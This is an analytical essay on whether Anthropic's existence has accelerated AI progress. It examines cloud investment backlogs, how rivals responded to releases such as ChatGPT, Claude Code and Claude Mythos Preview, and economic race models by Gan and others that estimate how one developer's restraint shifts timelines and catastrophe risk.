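The best evidence about R comes from the large cloud companies, which build most of the data centres. They could respond to Anthropic's success by building more for Anthropic, which counts as part of M, or by building more for other customers and their own models because Anthropic had shown that people would pay for AI.

Their backlogs offer some evidence of the first response. A backlog is the value of contracts that customers have signed but the company has not yet fulfilled. Google's cloud backlog grew from $106 billion to $514 billion in a year, according to Tunguz. MEXC's *Anthropic commits to spending $200 billion on Google’s cloud and chips* (2026) cites a May 2026 report by The Information that Anthropic had promised Google $200 billion over five years, more than 40% of the backlog that Google had just disclosed. Even if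 all $200 billion were excluded, Google's backlog would have roughly tripled over the year.

OpenAI has had a similar effect at the other cloud companies. It accounted for about $220 billion of the roughly $310 billion that Microsoft added to its backlog this year. Without OpenAI, Microsoft's backlog grew by 25%, a figure Tunguz takes from the company's finance chief. At Amazon, an additional $100 billion commitment from OpenAI made up more than 80% of the first-quarter increase in the backlog, according to a report quoted in Parekh's *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*.

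MZ (2026), who spent nine years signing large cloud contracts at Microsoft, doubted that two AI developers drive the growth of the cloud business, because the business was already very strong and growing fast. Backlogs also can't show what would have happened without a given developer's orders, since OpenAI might have ordered Google's capacity if Anthropic had not.

Cloud companies had planned most of the 2026 investment boom before Anthropic's sales rose sharply. When they reported their fourth-quarter results in early 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft together planned capital spending of $495 billion for the year, 61% more than in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026* puts the plans of five large companies at $660 billion to $690 billion. Anthropic's annualised revenue had only just passed $9 billion in January.

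By October, the planned 2026 spending of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft had risen to as much as $595 billion, according to figures in Fortune. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown to about $81 billion. If Anthropic's success in 2026 caused the whole increase in planned spending, it added about $100 billion. It almost certainly added much less, because OpenAI was also signing large contracts and computing equipment may have become more expensive.

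The early plans could also have included some of Anthropic's effect. According to the report Parekh quotes, Anthropic had already projected in late 2025 that it would pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft about $200 billion. The three companies may have raised their 2026 budgets because they expected this money.

There is good reason to think R is small. Futurum Group reports that all the large cloud companies say supply limits them, not demand. If they are already building as fast as they can, another customer mostly raises prices in the short run, and paying more for the same equipment doesn't bring any milestone forward. But higher prices also encourage manufacturers to expand, and some are now investing in Anthropic directly. The memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix joined its May funding round, according to the announcement published by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund.

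Anthropic's success also appears to have made its competitors richer. Amazon and Google, which rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell AI of their own, own nearly 30% of the company (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). At the IPO price, their stakes were worth more than $300 billion. *Amazon’s Bedrock Mix and Anthropic Deal Terms* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) attributes a rise in the profit margins of Amazon's cloud business mainly to customers' growing spending on Claude, at a time when other cloud companies' margins were flat or falling. Such profits make it easier for Amazon to justify new data centres, but they don't show that it built any because of them.

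According to *Alphabet 2Q26* (Hsiao, 2026), investors have also shifted from asking whether Alphabet could afford its AI spending to asking whether it could build fast enough. Anthropic's orders were a large part of the demand that changed their minds, but Google's other cloud customers also contributed.

### From Anthropic's dollars to weeks

The ChatGPT method gives a rough idea of how these effects on investment could change timelines. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing, and the large cloud companies planned to spend roughly $700 billion that year. Christiano guessed one to two weeks for 2% to 5%, or 0.4 to 0.5 weeks for each extra 1%. The last column multiplies the result by three to five, as the critic did.

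| Assumptions | Net increase | Christiano's conversion | The critic's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of Anthropic's spending is diverted, others don't react | $10 billion (1.4%) | Less than 1 week | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Half is diverted, others don't react | $20 billion (2.9%) | 1 to 1.5 weeks | 3 to 7 weeks |
| Half is diverted, others spend an extra $50 billion | $70 billion (10%) | 4 to 5 weeks | 12 to 25 weeks |

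The assumptions are illustrative, and the conversion is a guess from 2023. The conversion assumes a lasting increase in spending, which is reasonable for Anthropic because many of its contracts run for years. If Anthropic also made spending grow faster every year, the effect would keep increasing and the table would understate it.

The multiplier makes more sense for Anthropic's own spending than for other companies'. Anthropic uses nearly all of its computing power to develop frontier models or run them for customers, while the $700 billion also pays for ordinary cloud services, warehouses and much else. Any extra $50 billion would be spread over the same range of uses, so 25 weeks is probably too high. But an estimate that assumes nobody reacts to a company whose revenue grew about thirteenfold in a year is probably too low. The effect seems most likely to be between a few weeks and three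 months, depending mainly on R.

R could also become negative. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that investors treated the offering as a test of sentiment towards AI and technology companies generally. It went well enough that Anthropic sold 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million, before the banks took up their option to sell more. But Anthropic now has to publish its results every quarter, and weak results could make it harder for OpenAI and others to raise money too.

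## How rivals respond to a release

A release also affects other developers directly, whether or not it brings in any money. A rival can respond in at least three ways:

- It learns that something is possible and stops wasting time on approaches that don't lead there.
- It shifts researchers and chips away from other projects to match the release.
- It hurries out a product it already has, with less testing.

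Learning and shifting speed up research. Hurrying a product to market changes when the public gets it, but the research behind it is already done. Hurrying can still do harm, as it did with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and it can speed up research indirectly by bringing in feedback from users and money from investors. It can also slow research, because a popular product uses chips that researchers want. ChatGPT had frequent outages in its first months because OpenAI kept running out of processing power.

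How much a rival gains from learning about a release depends on what the rival was missing. In a 2023 forum discussion about Claude, one participant argued that there is often an obvious way to do a task, so others can repeat a success just from knowing that it happened. If the success took a clever trick, the news doesn't reveal the trick, though it may lead hundreds of people to look for it.

As a hypothetical example of shifting chips between projects, suppose a company closes its video generator and gives the chips to its main research programme, which then has 25% more computing power. With a research elasticity of 0.5, the value Gan uses, the programme moves about 12% faster. After a year it is about six weeks ahead of where it would have been. The frontier moves forward by six weeks only if this company was going to reach the next milestone first.

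### An estimate of three to five months

The most explicit estimate of Anthropic's effect on its rivals comes from the comments on Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023). In this forum post, Karnofsky suggests that a "successful, careful AI lab" could reduce the risks from AI. A commenter objected that such a company makes the leading developer "feel the heat", which speeds up research and makes careless releases more likely. Karnofsky asked for numbers. The commenter guessed that over the previous nine months, Anthropic's existence had led to two significant product features and brought timelines forward by three to five months. The commenter attributed most of this acceleration to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which they thought OpenAI had probably released earlier because of Anthropic.

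The commenter's main reason was that very few companies were close to the frontier. In mid-2023, they argued, nobody else had released anything as good as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Google had not been a serious competitor for seven months. Without Anthropic, OpenAI could have stayed at the level of ChatGPT for longer. It could then have released GPT-4 without hurrying to add plugins, which connect the model to other services, and a code interpreter, which lets it run programs. Anthropic had just enabled Claude to read about 75,000 words at once, so OpenAI would now need an impressive response. The commenter expected each new feature to pressure every other team to find the next one.

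The commenter also distrusted arguments that "others would have done it anyway". In the commenter's view, people who argue this are too certain about what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe, and ignore effects that are hard to calculate, such as a new company showing investors that competing with OpenAI is possible.

Karnofsky agreed that the effect exists, but thought it was small in a field with many players, because OpenAI would face strong competition whatever any single rival did. He had been more worried in mid-2022, before ChatGPT. By 2023 the race had started, and he thought one more careful competitor would speed it up much less. He still described himself as ambivalent.

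He also objected to how the commenter got from earlier releases to earlier AI, since releasing a product months sooner may not bring AI forward by the same number of months. He understood from press reports that OpenAI had rushed out a chatbot it would otherwise have bundled with GPT-4, so he thought an estimate should change the date of ChatGPT but not that of GPT-4. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, its researchers would have kept working. So would the other companies already active, which had enough money to work at nearly full speed for those few months. Policymakers would have started paying attention later, which matters to anyone who hopes that regulation will slow AI down.

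The last point has some support. In *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, Perrigo credits ChatGPT with alerting regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years. Amodei testified to the US Senate eight months after ChatGPT's launch.

Karnofsky had a financial interest in Anthropic through his wife, but the strength of his reply depends mostly on how many competitors there were. The commenter had the better case on that point in mid-2023. Karnofsky could answer that a company also feels pressure from rivals that haven't released anything yet, and Google had far more money and chips than Anthropic.

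There are still only a few companies at the frontier. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the two setting the pace, and calls the race between them the most pivotal. Google is probably close enough to count as a third. If Anthropic disappeared, OpenAI would lose one of its two nearest competitors.

The later forum post that says Anthropic shortens timelines "at least a little" mostly describes how competition hurries releases. Its author thinks Anthropic puts some pressure on OpenAI to release products with less care. Even a company unconcerned about human extinction has reason to delay a release to fix bugs and security holes, but it will tolerate more of them if a close competitor might launch first. The author thinks Anthropic probably gives away little through its research, because it revealed hardly anything about reasoning models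 until OpenAI and DeepSeek had done so. This would explain why the author's estimate is so much lower than three to five months. The author worries more that Anthropic makes the race more hostile, because openly trying to build AI that improves AI could persuade other companies and countries that they have to do the same.

### Why OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022

The estimate of three to five months is based mainly on the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI had spent 2022 preparing GPT-4, which it planned to release in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. In mid-November, its executives told surprised employees to release a chatbot in two weeks. They updated an unreleased chatbot that ran on an improved version of GPT-3, and ChatGPT came out thirteen days later. This account comes from *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a New York Times article reprinted in Khaleej Times that relies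 on people with knowledge of OpenAI's inner workings.

The same people gave two reasons for the change of plan. Some executives feared that rivals would upstage OpenAI by releasing their own chatbots before GPT-4. They also thought that releasing an old model quickly would bring in feedback to improve the new one.

According to Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, some OpenAI employees were nervous about rushing out an unfinished product, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, went ahead, hoping to beat "a competitor" to market. That competitor was quite possibly Anthropic. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that rumours had spread inside OpenAI that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. This is the best evidence for the commenter's view.

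In another forum discussion, a participant guessed, with about 30% confidence, that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because somebody there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. The reporting doesn't fit this guess very well, because OpenAI already had an unreleased chatbot and was planning others. Rumours about Claude are more likely to have affected the launch date than the research.

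OpenAI had other rivals to worry about. Meta had released a chatbot called BlenderBot that summer, and it flopped. In November, Meta withdrew Galactica, another language model, after three days. But Meta could have tried again, and Google had unreleased chatbots.

Some of the reported reasons for releasing ChatGPT have nothing to do with rival chatbots. Willison (2025) quotes a February 2023 Forbes article in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says of the chatbot, "None of us were that enamored by it." According to Forbes, OpenAI shelved it in autumn 2022 to work on tools for particular fields. The company changed its mind that November, after those tools failed to catch on internally and image generators such as Stable Diffusion caused a boom in AI products.

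Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, remembers an executive meeting devoted to whether to release ChatGPT. He told CNBC, in an interview that OODA Loop quotes, that people weren't sure it was right or worth their time, since OpenAI had few chips to spare and mostly made tools for developers and businesses. Altman favoured "just trying it".

OpenAI's employees seem to have expected little from ChatGPT. Some of them bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to the Atlantic article, which Willison (2023) quotes. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. The low expectations could count against the commenter, because a company that expects so few users has little reason to fear losing the market to Anthropic. But they could also support the commenter, because OpenAI wouldn't have needed a strong reason for a launch that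 seemed to matter so little, and a rumour about a former colleague's chatbot could have been enough. If so, other weak reasons could also have prompted the launch in a world without Anthropic.

If OpenAI had kept to its reported plan and launched its chatbots with GPT-4, the public would have got them on 14 March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT's actual release. That gap is a rough limit on the effect. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that fear of Anthropic caused the earlier launch should therefore expect an effect of about seven weeks.

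Three to five months is at or above the top of this range. The estimate is that high only if Anthropic was almost certainly the deciding factor in November, or if OpenAI also released GPT-4 early. GPT-4 came out in early 2023, as planned, so OpenAI would have had to hurry the plan itself because of Anthropic. This is possible, but nothing in the reporting suggests it. The effect on research was probably much smaller, because OpenAI had finished GPT-4's initial training in August 2022, before anyone decided to launch ChatGPT.

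### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic could have started the race in 2022. According to Perrigo, it finished training Claude that summer, when it had about 50 employees, and Claude was far more powerful than any chatbot Amodei had seen. Amodei held it back because he feared triggering a race to build bigger and more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. Anthropic says the training took place in the spring, which would make the gap longer. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4.

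In a February 2026 podcast, Amodei said that "probably the world gained a few months" from the decision, but that it was very expensive because Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI, as NDTV reported. He had been less sure in 2024, when he told Perrigo that he suspected it was the right thing to do, "but it's not totally clear-cut".

Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude could have gained little more than a few months, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT a few months later. It might have gained less, because Anthropic might not have had enough chips to offer Claude free to millions of people. But OpenAI didn't really have enough chips either, and ChatGPT still became famous.

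Anthropic's decision doesn't seem to have slowed research at rivals. OpenAI kept testing and fine-tuning GPT-4, Meta released its unsuccessful models, and DeepMind published its work on Sparrow. The decision did delay the public excitement and the investment and reorganisation that followed.

Claude also wasn't a complete secret. Amodei says that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models", and forum participants have said that news of Claude's abilities reached OpenAI employees. One of them ranked what a developer can do by how much it speeds up the field, starting with the least:

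1. Build nothing.
2. Build something and keep it completely secret.
3. Build something that competitors find out about.
4. Show it off in public demonstrations.
5. Release it.

In 2022 Anthropic ended up at the third step, whatever it had intended. The participant wanted to give it credit for restraint and pointed out that releasing ChatGPT was OpenAI's decision. Another participant agreed with the ranking but warned against praising a company just because it could have done something worse.

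So Anthropic may have either delayed the first popular chatbot or brought it forward, depending on the comparison. The table is based on two assumptions that favour a large effect: that rumours about Claude were the deciding factor in ChatGPT's launch, and that Claude would have been as popular as ChatGPT.

| World | First popular chatbot |
|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Claude as soon as it is ready | Summer 2022 |
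| Anthropic holds Claude back, but OpenAI hears about it | November 2022 |
| Anthropic doesn't exist, and OpenAI keeps to its plan | March 2023 |

Amodei compares the second row with the first and finds that the world gained a few months, while the commenter compares it with the third and finds that the world lost a few. Both could be right, but the commenter's comparison is the relevant one for judging whether Anthropic's existence accelerated AI.

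### Google after ChatGPT

Google's response to ChatGPT is the clearest case of a release changing a rival's research. Google first declared a "code red" and fast-tracked many of its AI products, and by early February 2023 it had more than a dozen in progress, according to Khaleej Times. It announced its chatbot, Bard, that month and opened it to the public in March. Bard ran on LaMDA, which Google had first described in 2021, so this early part of the response didn't need much new research.

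Google's research shifted next. Its leaders accepted the giant model that Jeff Dean had proposed without success after GPT-3. In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and in December it released the first Gemini models. This case offers an unusually good comparison, because the same company considered the same proposal before and after a release.

Google learned from ChatGPT that the public wanted this kind of product, but it doesn't seem to have learned much about the technology. Some people at bigger companies were annoyed by the hype and pointed out that the underlying methods weren't very new. Google also had a separate reason to hurry, because Microsoft had agreed to a $10 billion deal with OpenAI and was planning to put OpenAI's technology into Bing, which competes with Google's most profitable business. An equally good chatbot from a small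 company without Microsoft's backing might have worried Google less.

Gemini arrived nine months after GPT-4, so the reorganisation didn't advance the frontier in 2023. Its effect came later, when Google had become a close competitor to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Chinese search company Baidu was also preparing a chatbot like ChatGPT for March 2023. Karnofsky's claim about many players was therefore becoming more accurate at the time he made it, in large part because of ChatGPT. A release that turns one or two serious competitors into many may have a large effect, and the next release may have a much smaller one.

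If rumours about Claude brought ChatGPT forward, they also brought Google's reorganisation forward, by the same three and a half months at most. This is probably the main way Anthropic could have sped up its rivals' research in 2022 and 2023. But GPT-4 would have attracted attention anyway in March 2023, and Google might have reacted to it faster than it did to ChatGPT, because GPT-4 was a much better model.

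### OpenAI after Claude Code

By 2026 Anthropic was the company others were reacting to. OpenAI had copied the form of Claude Code within seven weeks, but took more than a year to reorganise. In March 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told employees at a company-wide meeting, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." According to Quartz, she wanted the company to concentrate on productivity, especially for business customers, and said Anthropic's recent gains should serve as a "wake-up call". Altman and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, were deciding which work to cut.

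The Wall Street Journal published her remarks on 16 March. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business* lists some products OpenAI had introduced in the previous year, including the Sora video generator, a web browser and a hardware device. Peers's *OpenAI, Musk and Focus* confirms the new strategy from The Information's own reporting. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools* describes the new strategy as a direct response to Anthropic's success with business customers, who were buying Claude Code and Cowork, a similar tool for office work.

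The long delay suggests that OpenAI was reacting to lost customers more than to the release of Claude Code. By the time of the meeting, Anthropic had an estimated 40% of the business AI market and OpenAI had fallen to 27%, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pivots to coding and enterprise as market share declines* (2026). An equally good coding agent that sold badly might not have changed OpenAI's plans.

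Part of the change was already under way before Simo spoke. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Pivoting to a Focus on Business and Productivity Only* notes that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 earlier that month with a focus on coding and agents. Training a model like that takes more than a couple of weeks, so OpenAI's researchers must have been working on coding for some time. But they may have been responding to Claude Code, which had been out for a year. The meeting may have affected the rest of the company more than the researchers.

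Evans (2026), a technology analyst, is sceptical about the whole exercise. He writes that OpenAI "re-re-refocuses" after a "code red" the year before, and that the projects it was dropping had been experiments to find something more durable than a model that others can match. Google, not Anthropic, had prompted the code red with Gemini 3. This supports Karnofsky, since OpenAI was already changing its plans under pressure from another competitor. Failed experiments also tend to end eventually. Without Anthropic, OpenAI would probably still have cut some of these projects, but it might not have moved the effort into coding.

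The move into coding matters because AI companies use coding agents for their own research. If OpenAI moved engineers from a video generator to a better coding agent, its researchers might benefit more than one would expect from the number of engineers moved. But much of the work of selling software to businesses is unrelated to research, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people or chips it moved.

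Some of the pressure Anthropic put on OpenAI originated with OpenAI and other developers. Anthropic released Claude Code together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it was rushing to finish because competitors were rushing out their own models. Attributing everything OpenAI did afterward to Anthropic, and everything Anthropic did beforehand to OpenAI, would count some months of acceleration twice.

Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic also affects release dates, though often by very little. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released a new coding model within minutes of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Both models were clearly finished by then, so moving either release by a few days would not have affected the research.

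### Google's coding team and Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Google responded to Anthropic's coding models by forming a team of DeepMind researchers and engineers to improve its own coding models. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took part directly. Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models* cites The Information's sources, who said that Google was under pressure from Anthropic's recent releases and that DeepMind researchers considered Anthropic's coding tools better than Gemini. According to Machine Heart's *Can Google Catch Up?*, Sebastian Borgeaud, who had overseen Gemini's initial training, led the team.

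Google's response is better evidence of faster research than OpenAI's change of strategy, because Google moved a senior researcher and part of the team's purpose was to train models on Google's private code for its own engineers to use. Android Authority reports that Brin wrote in a memo that the company "must urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution" (the ability to carry out long tasks on a computer) and turn its models into "primary developers". Machine Heart adds that the longer-term aims included AI that improves itself.

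Google had other reasons to form its coding team. OpenAI was selling coding agents too, and by 2026 every leading developer hoped to automate its own programming. Without Anthropic, DeepMind's researchers would have compared Gemini with OpenAI's tools instead, and Google would probably have formed a similar team once it saw it was behind. If Google would otherwise have formed the team six months later, and the team made Google's research 10% faster, the company gained about 18 days of research progress.

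It's unclear whether Claude Mythos Preview influenced Google's decision to form the team. Anthropic announced Mythos that same month, but Machine Heart attributes Google's reaction to Claude Opus 4.7, which followed nine days later, and the researchers' complaints were about coding tools they could compare with Gemini. Companies usually take more than a few days after a rival's announcement to choose a leader and write memos, so Google may have been worried for some time before either model appeared.

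Anthropic held back Mythos much as it had held back Claude in 2022, but this time it announced the model publicly. It gave access only to selected organisations, so most customers could not switch to the model and rivals had less commercial reason to hurry. But it also published test results, which showed rivals how much better a model could be. This is the fourth of five steps in the forum participant's ranking.

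OpenAI's later progress can't show how much the company learned from the Mythos announcement. OpenAI might have matched Mythos's score by about August anyway, so only a much faster catch-up would suggest that it responded to the announcement. Even that could have come from a model OpenAI was already training in April.

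## What models of an AI race predict when one developer slows down

Real releases don't show what rivals would have done without them. A modeller can work this out for hypothetical companies in a simplified race, by making one developer slow down and calculating how the others would respond if they followed their own interests. Economists published several such models in 2026. Gan's is the most useful for estimating acceleration because it includes arrival dates as well as risks.

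### Gan's contest

Three equally advanced developers race through the period that Gan's arrival formula covers, which ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At the start, each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power to put into capability research. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

A developer that does more research finishes sooner, which is worth something in itself because money now is better than money later. It also has better odds of winning a prize, which stands for commercial leadership. But faster research makes a catastrophe more likely, and a catastrophe wipes out all three companies, whoever caused it. Each developer therefore tries to maximise:

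U = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

- H is the cumulative hazard, the danger from all the developers added up over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a hazard of 1.39 means a 75% risk.
- T is the month in which this developer finishes.
- r is the discount rate, 0.25% a month.
- B is the stake, meaning what the company is worth if there is no catastrophe, whether or not it wins.
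- Π is the prize, which Gan sets at three times B.
- p is the developer's probability of winning the prize.

A developer's probability of winning the race is e^(−κT) divided by the sum of the same expression for all the developers, where T is the number of months a developer needs to finish and κ measures how much a head start matters. Gan uses a κ of 0.075 per month, so a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A developer one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

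### The value of a month

Delay can make this period safer because safety research continues in the meantime. In Gan's baseline, each extra month of it cuts the danger at every later stage by about 8%. Delay also has a cost, since the world spends longer with dangerous systems that already exist. The value of a month is the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes, after subtracting this cost:

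V(x) = H′(x) / τ(x)

Here x is the research share, H′(x) is the hazard that a little more research adds, and τ(x) is the number of months that the same research saves. When all three developers put 50% of their compute into research, V is 8.3% a month. If they all took one month longer, the cumulative hazard would fall by about 0.083, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%.

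A single developer doesn't count all of this benefit. With N equal developers, its own research causes only 1/N of the hazard, so a month of its own delay removes V/N. It compares this with what the month would cost:

- It would receive everything a month later, a loss of r, or 0.25%.
- It would be less likely to win the prize. With three level developers, a month changes the probability of winning by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is worth 3B, so this costs 0.05B. The developer expects 2B in total (its stake of B and a one-third chance of 3B), so the loss is 2.5%.

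The two costs add up to 2.75%. The developer stops speeding up when its share of the hazard, V/3, reaches the same figure, which happens when V is about 8.3%. For any number of developers, the condition is:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where π is the prize as a share of everything the industry could be worth, Π/(Π + NB), or one half in the baseline. Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. A developer accepts another month of delay only if the month removes at least that much hazard.

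Delay is much easier to justify under a common rule that sets one research share for every company. Some company wins the prize however fast they all go, so delay loses the industry only the 0.25% from discounting. The share that maximises the companies' joint profits is then just 0.06% of compute, which lengthens the period from 18 months to 69 and lowers the risk of catastrophe to 6%. This benchmark counts only the companies' own losses.

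The AI industry has no similar rule. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and three other companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits in September 2026, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan argues that companies wouldn't keep a voluntary pledge to limit speed, because each would gain by breaking it.

### One developer nearly stops

Gan finds that if only one of the three developers commits to the 0.06% share, its rivals cut their research from 50% of compute to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one the common rule achieves.

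The rivals' new arrival date follows from the paper's arrival formula, although the paper doesn't state it. With research at 35%, 2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/35) × 1.83, or about 3.19, so T is about 20 months. The arrival dates in the table are calculated this way, and the other figures are Gan's.

| Research share of the restrained developer | Rivals' research share | Rivals' arrival | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if all three had the restrained share |
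|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 18.5 months | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 18.7 months | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 20.1 months | 57% | 6% |

A developer that races instead of nearly stopping therefore brings the milestone forward by about two months. This acceleration comes entirely from its effect on its rivals' incentives. All three developers start level, so without that effect the other two would still finish in 18 months.

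Most of the drop in risk comes from the one developer nearly stopping, because Gan attributes a third of the hazard to it. If the rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%, so their slowing down accounts for only about 4 of the 18 percentage points. In Gan's model, the three companies are equally dangerous. If Anthropic's systems are safer than its rivals', its withdrawal would remove less than a third of the hazard, and the benefit would depend more on how its rivals respond.

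Two months is also close to the 2.3-month delay from removing a third of the research compute in a field that shares all its findings. Adding the two figures together would be a mistake, because the two-month figure is for a field in which every developer keeps its discoveries private.

### When rivals speed up instead

When one developer slows down, each rival becomes more likely to win and so has more to lose from a catastrophe, which gives it a reason to slow down too. But the contest between the remaining rivals also becomes closer to even, so a head start adds more to a rival's chance of winning, which gives it a reason to speed up. In Gan's contest, a month's head start adds 1.7 percentage points to the probability of winning when that probability is one third, and 1.9 when it is one half.

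For a small amount of restraint, Gan shows that rivals slow down if

Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if the ratio is smaller. With two developers the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times the stake, and with four, more than eight times. The baseline has three developers and a prize of exactly three times the stake, so a very small slowdown gets no response at all.

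A near stop does get a response in the baseline, because it moves each rival's probability of winning most of the way from one third to one half. If one of three developers withdraws completely, the same payoffs imply that its rivals slow down whenever the prize is larger than the stake, and speed up when it is smaller. (This threshold is a calculation from Gan's equations, assuming each rival still causes a third of the original hazard.)

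It's hard to say which side of the boundary the real companies are on. OpenAI has little business outside AI, so the prize is probably large compared with what it would keep if it lost. Google would still have its search engine and advertising business, at least for a while, so the prize is probably smaller relative to what it would keep. The two companies could therefore respond to a slowdown at Anthropic in opposite ways. Gan's model can't show this because it gives every developer the same stake.

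Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more optimistic about restraint. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. According to *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago article about the paper, a firm that can convincingly commit to more caution should cause its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can benefit. Making such a commitment convincing is hard for a company with investors and large computing bills.

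### Adding or removing a developer

A developer slowing down is a different case from that developer never having existed. Gan also models races with different numbers of developers, keeping the prize, the stake and each developer's computing power the same.

| Developers | Racing hurdle | Research share | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% a month | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
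| 3 | 8.3% a month | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% a month | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

On these figures, the third developer's presence brings the milestone forward by almost ten months, five times the effect of the same developer racing instead of nearly stopping. This gap is suspicious because a developer that finishes four years after its rivals has only about a 1% chance of the prize, so it is practically out of the race.

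The explanation is the table's assumption that the total hazard at a given speed is the same however many developers there are. With two developers, each therefore causes half of the hazard instead of a third, and has more reason to be careful. When one of three developers nearly stops, the other two still count for only a third each.

Gan also considers the case where the danger from each developer's systems doesn't depend on how many developers there are. This seems more realistic for a world without Anthropic, since closing Anthropic wouldn't make OpenAI's models more dangerous. The hurdle for two developers is then 7.5% a month. Judging from the hurdles Gan reports at other research shares, this means a research share of about 35% and a period of about 20 months, the same as when the third developer nearly stops. The third developer's effect falls from almost ten months to about two.

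Under the alternative, adding a fourth developer can even have the opposite effect on each company's research. The hurdle falls from 8.3% with three developers to 8.0% with four, so each company would do slightly less. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, because there are more frontier systems that could go wrong.

Neither version accounts for rivals taking over the chips of a company that closes. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do consider a fixed pool of industry resources, and find that when more companies divide it, a larger share goes to speed rather than safety. If this is right, the field would slow down without Anthropic even if its competitors got all of its computing power, because the remaining companies would spend a larger share of the pool on safety. Above a certain number of companies, those in this model race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm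 than good, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, and racing gives them a chance of winning.

The effect of a new entrant also depends on what kind of organization it is. According to the University of Chicago article, a government project that put safety before speed could make private competitors more cautious. Unlike a government project, Anthropic has to win customers from OpenAI to pay for its chips, so this claim gives Anthropic's defenders limited support for arguing that a careful entrant need not speed up the race.

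### What Gan puts into the model

Gan assumes how hard AI companies race instead of estimating it. The 75% risk and the number of companies come from the same AI Futures Project example as the 18 months, and the 50% research share is Gan's own assumption. Gan then sets κ, the strength of competition, so that 50% is each developer's best choice. The model therefore can't be evidence that competition causes companies to race at this speed. It shows how one developer's restraint would affect the others if these assumptions were true.

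The results are very sensitive to κ. If a head start matters half as much, racing developers put 8% of their compute into research and take 29.4 months. If it matters twice as much, they put in 95% and take 14.6 months. Both changes are larger than the two-month change from one developer's restraint. Nobody has measured how much a one-year lead improves a company's chance of dominating the AI industry. The method also fails if the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes 50% research the best choice.

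Delay and a common rule both help much less when the full-speed risk is lower. If that risk is 25% instead of 75%, the value of a month at 50% research falls from 8.3% to 1.7%, and a common rule reduces the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

Several simplifications affect the two-month figure in particular:

- Developers choose their research share once and can't change it when a rival pulls ahead or drops back.
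- Revenue from customers doesn't affect their choices, so a developer that slows down doesn't lose the income it needs for its next data centre.
- Compute grows at the same rate whatever the developers do, which leaves out any effect on investment.
- Nobody learns from anybody else's research.

Gan drops the last assumption in the version of the model where everyone publishes immediately. The developers then slow all the way to the pace of the common rule. None of them can get ahead, so research no longer improves anyone's odds of winning, and each developer's research moves the whole field closer to danger. This seems to contradict Anthropic's reason for keeping such research private, which is to avoid speeding up AI progress.

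Gan makes the shared rate of progress depend on the developers' average research share rather than their combined research. Three companies that pool their work therefore advance no faster than one working alone at the same share, so the model leaves out the speedup from shared research that makes people worry about spillover. Gan also points out that, in practice, companies publish late and release only some of their research, and that what they publish reaches foreign competitors who have not promised to publish anything.

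### Rivals who can see each other stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets companies respond during the race. Two firms advance at full speed, and each can stop at any time but can't restart. Pushing the frontier further risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the risk disappears once both stop.

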